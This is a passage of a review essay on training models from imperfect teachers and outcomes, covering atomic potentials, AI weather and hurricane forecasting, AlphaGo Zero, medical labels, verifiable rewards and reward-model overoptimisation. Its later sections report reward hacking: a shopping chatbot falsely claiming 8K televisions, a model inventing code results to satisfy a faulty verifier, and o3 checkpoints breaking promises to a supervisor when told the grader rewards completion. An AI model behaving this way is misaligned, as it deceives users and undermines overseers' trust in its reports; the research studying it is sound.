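| Fine-tuned on arrangements from the original potential | 32.27 |
| Fine-tuned on arrangements guided by HSE06 | 31.35 |
| HSE06 itself | 31.40 |
| Experiment | 31.15 |

The first version had accurate labels, but training on them hardly changed the predicted volume. The original potential makes the crystal too large, so its simulations rarely produce the more compact arrangements that are likely under HSE06, and the fine-tuned potential had few examples of them to learn from. A set of measurements can have the same weakness if it covers only cases to which the approximate model gave a high probability.

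### Potentials fitted to experiment

Experiments can still constrain a potential through properties that depend on many arrangements at once, such as a crystal's stiffness or the spacing of its atoms. Calculating such a property requires a simulation that visits many arrangements and averages over them. To fit the property, researchers need to know how the average would respond to a small change in the potential. They can estimate this by reweighting the arrangements they already have. If the change alters the energy of an arrangement by ΔU, its weight in the average changes by a factor of

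exp(−ΔU / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An arrangement whose energy rises by kT, for example, keeps about 37% of its weight, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

Röcken and Zavadlav (2023) applied this to titanium in *Accurate machine learning force fields via experimental and simulation data fusion*. They first trained a network on 5,704 DFT calculations. They then trained it to match titanium's measured elastic constants, which describe its stiffness, at four temperatures, and to give zero pressure when the simulated crystal had its measured size. In this second stage, one version trained only on the experimental data, while another alternated between experimental and DFT data.

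The DFT-trained network's predictions of shear modulus, a measure of resistance to twisting, were off by 24% on average over 22 temperatures. Both versions trained with experimental data reduced this error to below 3%, although they used measurements from only four of those temperatures.

Röcken and Zavadlav also checked properties they had not fitted. All three networks predicted the crystal's vibrations well. The measured diffusion coefficient of liquid titanium, which describes how fast its atoms spread, is 5.3 ± 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. In the same units, the DFT-trained network gave 5.70, the version that alternated gave 5.19, and the version that finished with experimental data alone gave 5.05. Fitting to measurements of the solid therefore slightly improved the predictions for the liquid.

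When the second stage used only experimental data, the typical energy error compared with DFT rose from 6 to 385 meV per atom. The network had shifted all its energies by about the same amount, and the experimental data didn't prevent this because stiffness and pressure depend on how the energy changes, not on its absolute value. Alternating between experimental and DFT data kept the error at 8 meV per atom.

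The DFT labels also supplied information that the measurements lacked. In earlier work on diamond, networks trained from random weights on only measured mechanical properties matched those properties, but their predicted vibrations differed substantially. Many potentials fit a handful of measurements equally well. Pretraining on DFT labels starts the network near a physically reasonable potential, and training on the measurements then changes it only slightly.

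Matin, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Potentials with the Iterative Boltzmann Inversion*, found a similar benefit in aluminium. Their DFT-trained potential made the liquid metal too orderly. They added a correction that depends only on the distances between pairs of atoms and fitted it to the measured structure of the liquid. The correction also brought predicted diffusion closer to experiment, though they had not fitted it to diffusion data.

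*Going beyond density functional theory accuracy* (Gumber, Alzate-Vargas and colleagues, 2025) refined potentials for two nuclear fuels, uranium dioxide and uranium nitride, using X-ray absorption spectra. These spectra depend on the distances between an atom and its neighbours. The potential for uranium dioxide had inherited from its DFT teacher an atomic spacing about 1.5% too large. Measured spectra existed only for uranium, and refining the potential with spectra for uranium alone made it much worse. The researchers therefore calculated artificial spectra for both elements in each fuel, assuming a perfect crystal with the measured spacing.

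The spacing therefore provided most of the experimental information in this refinement. The refined potentials matched the measured spacing over a wide range of temperatures, although the researchers had fitted each one at only a single low temperature. Gumber and colleagues also report better predictions of other structural properties. Those predictions are stronger evidence for the method than the spacing results, because the spacing was part of the training target. The failure with uranium alone shows that fitting to a measurement of only part of a system can make the rest of the model worse.

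### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Researchers who train language models face a similar choice when careful human labels are expensive. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and weak ones. Their main experiments assumed that a correct label cost $1 and that a weak label, from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, cost $0.10. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions.

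| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the budget would have bought too few correct ones to learn from. A mixture worked best with a medium budget, and weak labels were a waste with a large one. At $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels had roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so about half the money went on each kind. At $1,025, weak labels made up 30% of the total but took only about 4% of the money.

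Like the DFT labels in Jha and colleagues' experiment, the weak labels were useful because they produced most of the model's improvement before it was trained on better labels. But a language model has already learned a great deal from text, so it depends less on weak labels than a network that starts from random weights. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels did not reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter model had learned, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model had learned. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten. Mallen and Belrose consider this weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels, partly because GPT-4o-mini had received other training that may have helped. If the pattern holds for today's much stronger models, weak labels will be worth buying only at very small budgets, at least for questions on which correct labels exist.

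The prices in these experiments also leave out the cost of training the weak labeller. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correct labels, more than the largest budget in the table could buy. This omission does not matter if the weak labeller represents a hurried person, who needs no such training, but a developer who had to train the labeller would do better to use those 8,000 labels directly.

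A developer can also choose which questions get correct labels. Mallen and Belrose chose the ones the model was least certain about after learning from the weak labels. At $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Smith and colleagues used a similar rule for their coupled-cluster calculations, choosing the molecules on which eight networks disagreed most. Such rules find gaps in what a model has learned, but they can miss systematic errors that the model has copied with confidence.

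The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues address that weakness by using correct labels to find and discard the teacher's likely mistakes, whereas delta-learning is meant to repair them. Discarding is often the only option for a yes-or-no question or a written answer, because knowing an answer is wrong does not always reveal the right one. Discarding mistakes also leaves the student with few examples of the questions that are hardest for its teacher. If the student makes the same mistakes on those questions, only correct labels for them can fix the problem.

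## Training on outcomes instead of judgements

A correct label can come from a better judge or from a record of what happened, such as the temperature at noon or the winner of a game. A student trained on such records can learn things the teacher never learned.

### Weather forecasts and reanalyses

A conventional weather forecast is a simulation that starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations for air movement and heat step by step. Most developers of AI forecasters trained their models on a reanalysis instead of training them to imitate such simulations. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining a physical model with observations. The usual choice is ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces and which gives hourly values since 1940 on a global 0.25-degree grid. ECMWF made it with a version of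 the forecasting model that it ran for most of 2016, according to *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025).

Meteorologists call the combining step data assimilation. In its simplest form, for one place and time, it is

reanalysis = short forecast + w × (observation − short forecast)

where w is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. Suppose the physical model predicts 14 °C with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 1 reads 17 °C. Then w is 0.8 and the reanalysis gives 16.4 °C. Real systems also use each observation to correct neighbouring places and other variables. Far from any observation, the reanalysis is simply the model's own short forecast.

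An AI model that learns to forecast five days ahead therefore trains on labels that include observations from the fifth day. If the physical model's five-day forecasts are usually too cold in a region with many thermometers, the labels mostly lack that error, so training does not push the AI model to reproduce it. This is how an AI model can be more accurate than the kind of physical model that helped make its training data. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a network that was trained on reanalysis data and forecasts ten days of weather in under a minute. On 90% of 1,380 test targets, the network was significantly more accurate than the best operational systems that issue a single forecast.

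These networks still depend on physical models in other ways. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that most of them start each forecast from an analysed state of the atmosphere. They also learn any errors that remain in the reanalysis after it has been corrected with observations.

### Hurricanes that are too weak

One of those errors is that ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. It gives average winds over grid cells more than 20 kilometres across, while a hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its eye. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, note that reanalyses understate these winds by even more than the coarse grid would explain. A network that copies ERA5 faithfully will therefore forecast storms that are too weak.

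Errors can come from the loss function as well as the labels. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) found that the storms in the AI models' forecasts became even weaker as the forecasts looked further ahead, up to about 72 hours, and attributes this partly to the loss function. Suppose a storm with 100-knot winds is equally likely to be at point A or point B tomorrow, and the other point will have 20-knot winds. A forecast that puts the storm at A is either exactly right or wrong by 80 knots at both points, so its mean squared error is 3,200 on average. A forecast of 60 knots at both points is always wrong by 40 knots at each, so its mean squared error is 1,600. Training on squared error therefore favours a blurred storm with winds of only 60 knots. Training on measured winds would lead to the same forecast, because they also average 60 knots at each point.

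Researchers can avoid the blurring by predicting a storm's peak wind directly, wherever the storm is. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) does this for AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecaster. Its model uses delta-learning, which means it takes the AIFS forecast around the storm and predicts the difference between the forecast's peak wind and the value in IBTrACS, a worldwide archive of observed storm tracks and strengths. The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the system in a few hours from one scientist's instructions. The system trained on storms from 2016 to 2024, and the table shows its average error in knots on storms from 2025, for forecasts from 12 hours to a week ahead. Rapid intensification means a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours.

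| Forecast | All storms | Rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 28.9 | 71.1 |
| AIFS with the correction | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| FNV3, Google's cyclone model | 10.2 | 23.8 |
| US National Hurricane Center | – | 20.1 |

AIFS forecasts were 28.8 knots too low on average. This is almost exactly their average absolute error, so nearly every forecast was too low. The correction reduced this bias to 1.9 knots. During rapid intensification, however, the corrected forecasts were still 19.5 knots too low on average, and those of Google's model and the human forecasters were similarly low. The remaining differences between the three are not statistically significant.

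Gomez and colleagues earlier used observed storm intensities to correct two other AI forecasters, and the corrected forecasts were accurate up to five days ahead. Even with a linear correction, the AI forecasts provided useful information that the storm's starting conditions did not. The networks had learned to predict a storm's surroundings well but got its strength wrong.

Google used both kinds of label from the start. Its cyclone model learned from reconstructed past weather and from a database of observed hurricanes, according to *Google’s AI model just nailed the forecast for the strongest Atlantic storm*. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for 2025. In the Atlantic, it predicted storm positions slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead, and at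 most ranges it predicted intensity about as well. ECMWF's physical model predicted intensity there little or no better than a simple baseline built from past storms. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google's model again led all other publicly available models on storm position in 2026, up to 6 September.

### Forecasts without a physical model

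Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, built a forecasting system without a physical model. The system, ObsCast, covers the mainland United States and has two networks. The first takes satellite images, radar and data from nearby weather stations, and learns to predict the measurements at a given station. Once trained, it can estimate the weather at any point on a fine grid. The second network uses these estimates as labels to learn to forecast up to 18 hours ahead from raw observations, so its teacher is a network that learned from measurements.

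The table shows how much smaller the typical errors of ObsCast's estimates were than those of an official US analysis.

| Quantity | At stations used in training | At stations held out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Specific humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

ObsCast kept its advantage where it had no labels, but much of that advantage disappeared for temperature, dew point and wind. Its forecasts were also more accurate than those of three physical models at most ranges. Beyond 14 hours, however, it predicted temperature slightly less well than the best US regional model, and it did badly along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside its grid. Physical models can still use the laws of motion where observations are lacking.

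This difficulty is worse for global models. *HealDA* (2026) names several models, such as GraphDOP, that learn to predict future observations directly and so avoid the biases of reanalyses. But Zhao and colleagues report that global models trained only on observations still perform much worse than operational physical models and typically work at a resolution of about 100 kilometres. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) trains on reanalysis and raw observations together. The reanalysis fills gaps in the observations with physically consistent values, and the observations correct the reanalysis where they exist.

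### Go without human games

In the board game Go, the rules determine the winner exactly, and a computer can play as many games as it has time for. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs still began with human teachers, using a network that learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. One version beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a successor that used no human games.

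Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned. A single network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to 1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves to a new position, which the network evaluates, and the program generally prefers the moves that it explored most. When the game ends, the winner z is 1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

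(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the probability the search gave to each move. AlphaGo Zero therefore did not learn from results alone. It learned its evaluations from results, but for its choice of moves its own search was the teacher.

That search plays much better than the network because it looks ahead. Copying it improves the network, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. This network's teacher therefore improved during training, unlike Stockfish, which stayed fixed while the chess network trained on its evaluations. Without the game results, the network's evaluations could come to match the search's but have nothing to do with who wins.

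The result of a single game is a very noisy label for a position in the middle of it. If the player to move wins from a certain kind of position 60% of the time, the labels are 1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest. Over many games the labels average 0.2, and the network learns this average. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Both the absence of human teachers and a better network design contributed to this result. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design were each worth about 600 Elo points. A fairer comparison is with a network of the same design that they trained on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating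 it within a day of starting to train.

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and used hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so a program that starts from human games can exceed human strength if it then trains on results. The larger AlphaGo Zero was still much weaker without search, with a rating of 3,055 instead of 5,185.

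### Knee pain and X-rays

Doctors cannot simulate outcomes millions of times, but they can record some, such as how much a patient's knee hurts. Radiologists usually grade arthritis in knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale misses.

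Emma Pierson, David Cutler and colleagues trained a network on about 25,000 knee X-rays to predict the pain score each patient had reported for that knee, instead of the radiologist's grade, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. A network trained on radiologists' grades would at best have learned to apply their grading scale consistently. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points between patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points between patients with the same network score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%.

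The network's score predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, so its accuracy cannot be fully explained by the network recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network's score explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

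The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so it is a poor guide to how much an individual patient hurts. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee it used. But the result shows that X-rays contain signs of pain that the standard grade leaves out. If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%, although nobody has tested whether those patients would benefit.

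Outcome labels are harder to get than judgements. According to slides from the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with the radiologist's reading, but X-rays matched to patients' pain are much rarer.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, using facts from patients' records, such as age and sex, as labels. It estimated age to within about three years on average. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors could not tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, so their judgements could not have taught the network to do it.

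### Checkable answers and stronger teachers

A program can check a language model's answers to mathematics problems with known answers, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made reinforcement learning with rewards based on such checks, called verifiable rewards, famous with its R1 models. One of them, R1-Zero, was trained this way without first seeing any worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

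DeepSeek also compared this kind of training with distillation on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the same competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%. Distillation also took much less computation. But R1 had learned its skill largely from checked answers, so the distilled model benefited indirectly from training on outcomes.

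A checked answer gives the student little information. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student gets a single score for a whole solution, which does not directly show which other steps would have been better, whereas a teacher can give a probability for every possible next token at every step. Learning from outcomes also requires some successes. If a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6%, so it will nearly always learn nothing from that problem. *Residual Advantage* (2026) notes that, with practical budgets, much of the gain from this training comes from making the model more reliable at what it can already do. A teacher's solution can lead the student to solutions it would not have reached by itself.

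Advice that suits the teacher can also be wrong for the student. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that a small step towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward if the teacher tends to favour moves from which the student is less likely to succeed. Suppose a problem has a long, plain method and a short, clever one. The student succeeds 60% of the time with the plain method and 20% of the time with the clever one. It chooses each method half the time, so its overall success rate is 40%. The teacher is good at the clever method and chooses it 80% of the time. If the student copies this preference before it has learned the clever method, its success rate falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. Checking the student's answers would reveal this drop, but the distillation loss would improve.

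Newer methods combine the two signals. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* uses checked answers to adjust how far the student moves toward the teacher, and lets the student go beyond the teacher where the teacher's preferences agree with the results. In tests with two teacher-student pairs, the students learned faster and had better final scores on eight sets of mathematics problems than with distillation alone.

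Developers can also collect outcomes with a small model and pass on what it learned to a larger one. Yu and colleagues did this by teaching the larger model how reinforcement learning had changed the smaller one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this approach raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 48.3% to 58.3% in four hours on eight graphics processors.

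These experiments do not establish a model size at which training on outcomes becomes better than distillation, because they differ in base model, teacher and amount of computation. Whether a stronger teacher is available probably matters more than size. A small model usually has one, and distillation is then the quicker way to improve it. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy, and so has to rely more on outcomes.

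### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

An outcome can be measured accurately and still be the wrong one to train on. US hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm trained to predict future health costs. As *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recounts, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores for the same need. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

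Cost is a real outcome that hospitals record carefully, but as a label for need it has a systematic error, which the student copies just as it would copy a teacher's. A test against later costs would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs, as its developers had intended. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the figures come from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the same error can occur wherever spending depends on access to care as well as illness.

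Outcomes can also be missing for particular kinds of case. Suppose 1,000 patients have a flat, pale mole, and 20 of the moles are cancerous. A doctor takes samples from only the 50 that patients say have changed, and finds cancer in 10. A network that sees only photographs and laboratory results would learn that flat, pale moles are cancerous 20% of the time. If the researchers counted every untested mole as harmless, it would learn 1%. The true figure is 2%, which the network could not learn from either version of the data. Every laboratory result is correct, but results exist only for the moles the doctor judged worth testing. Testing a random sample of the other moles would fix this, but it would involve many unnecessary procedures.

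Weather records have similar gaps. Gomez and colleagues had to drop forecasts that had no later measurement in the archive, including those for some storms that had weakened. Their model could therefore learn how strong a storm will be if it survives, but not how likely it is to die out.

Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. Forecasters determine a storm's official track only after it has ended. Allen and colleagues found that replacing the official starting values with those available at the time raised their errors by at most 0.3 knots, so the delay hardly matters here. A delay matters much more for a cancer that takes ten years to appear, because hospitals may have changed their scanners and treatments by then.

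Even the official track contains some judgement. Cangialosi and colleagues describe it as "a subjectively smoothed representation of the storm history", which can differ from a hurricane's precisely known position by 5 to 10 miles. The events that matter most may also be too rare to learn from. The 2025 Atlantic season had an unusually high proportion of rapid intensification, but only 23 episodes of it. Allen and colleagues gave such cases double weight in training, but had so few to test on that the true average error could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 29 knots.

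For many judgements, people haven't agreed on what to measure. The rules of Go determine who won, and a pain score records how much a patient says it hurts, but no later event shows whether a summary was fair or a piece of advice was wise. Outcomes give only partial evidence of safety, because a program that nobody has attacked may still be easy to break into. Checking a final answer also doesn't check the reasoning behind it. To train a model on these qualities, developers still need a person or another model to judge them.

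## Optimising against an approximate grader

When a quality can't be checked against an outcome, developers usually train a language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, which has been trained to predict a judge's ratings. The reward model is the teacher here, but it grades the student's own answers instead of providing answers to copy.

A student that imitates a teacher encounters the teacher's errors about as often as they occur in the training cases. Searching for high-scoring answers makes some of those errors more common, because an answer can score highly either by being good or by being overrated.

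### The best of n candidates

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The grader's error is unrelated to quality and averages 0 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of 5. Someone generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The last column of the table describes a second grader with a rare fault.

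| Candidates (n) | Winner's score | Winner's error | Winner's true quality | True quality with the faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 | −4.2 |

The first grader's errors average 0 over all the candidates, yet it overrates the winner of 100 by 8 points on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error both average 0, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

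score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the fraction is 9/25, so each extra point of score gained by searching more adds only 0.36 points of quality.

Quality can fall if a few errors are far larger than a normal distribution allows. The second grader is the same as the first, except that one answer in 1,000 has a true quality of −10 and a score of 30. Ten candidates rarely include such an answer, but 1,000 candidates include at least one 63% of the time, and that answer then gets the highest score. A test on 100 random answers would miss this fault nine times out of ten.

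### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large one. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

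They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas for the gain in true score, R, are

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

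reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how much optimisation helps, and β describes how quickly that help wears off. Both depend on the reward model and must be fitted separately for each method. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain would peak at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and return to 0 when d is 4, which takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

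Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher true score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The labels in this experiment contained no random error, because the large model always preferred the answer it scored higher. The decline therefore came from the small models' failure to copy their teacher. In earlier sections, such departures from the teacher sometimes made a student more accurate. Here, optimisation selected the departures that raised the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding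 length after it stops being useful. Their experiment leaves out another source of error, the gap between what human judges prefer and what they actually want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

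Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true score is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the most that anyone can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The expected quality of the best of many normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

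They tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on comparisons it labelled. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak true score closely followed √(log M), even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence developers allow should grow no faster than log M, since further divergence brings no gain and the true score may fall.

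### Verifiers that make mistakes

Verifiers, the programs that check answers, also make mistakes. A set of tests can pass a faulty program (a false positive), and an answer checker can reject a correct answer because of its format (a false negative).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) argues that the outcome of training depends on a single number, J, the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. The training method compares several solutions to the same problem, so it favours correct solutions on average only if J is positive. If the verifier rejects correct solutions and accepts wrong ones at the same rate η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor that also appears in Angluin and Laird's result for noisy labels. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems and added random errors to the verifier. Before training,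 the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

With J at 0, the model barely improved, unlike the Qwen mathematics model that gained a lot from random rewards. According to the paper's theory, when J is positive, noise merely slows training. But the runs ended after two passes through the data, so they do not show whether those with noisy rewards would have caught up.

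Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more grader error on simple programming problems. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored about 89 out of 100 when trained with correct test results. With error rates of up to 20% in those results, it scored within 1 point of the error-free model, though the runs varied enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. It scored about 2 points lower than the error-free model at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%.

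This noise was unusually mild because each error reversed the results of every solution to a problem, which inverted the ranking on that problem and left the rankings on other problems intact. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped each test result separately at a rate of 10%, the final score was about 3 points lower than without noise. They also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90 for real tests. They ran each judge only once.

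A student can learn to trigger a grader's systematic errors but not its random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums with decimal numbers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic false negatives had the same effect. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

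Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, it was soon accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Because almost every answer then earned the reward, J approached 0 and the model stopped improving. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run, made up the result, and ended with almost no correct answers.

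The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One pattern of errors made training collapse, while another that included all the same errors and more only made it level off. A verifier's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when a model trains against it.

Studies disagree about how much random error training can tolerate. Egashira and colleagues cite an earlier claim that flipping 40% of labels does little harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges such claims and questions whether they hold when the supposedly noisy data contains no correct labels. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, but that they also lower final performance when training has a fixed budget and a KL divergence penalty. The size of this drop varies greatly between models. The paper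 also finds that performance plateaus or collapses when the model can exploit false positives, while systematic errors that the model cannot trigger do more gradual or limited harm.

### Ratings given after the consequences

People's ratings have exploitable errors too. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The true value of the conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that lacked a feature they needed. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

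A larger language model played the customers and rated the chatbot. When it gave its ratings straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the true value fell below zero. One chatbot learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. In the other version, the researchers simulated the purchase and told the customer whether the product met the requirement, then asked for a rating. Training then raised both satisfaction and true value.

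Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share with regrets | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings could not distinguish the two chatbots, so collecting more ratings would not have revealed the problem. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot's claims do not affect the simulated outcome. But the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. This shop was also easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features. Simulating the results of medical or career advice would be far harder.

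### Learning the grader instead of the task

A student may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the task. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a student acts just like one that is trying to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

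They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

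| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

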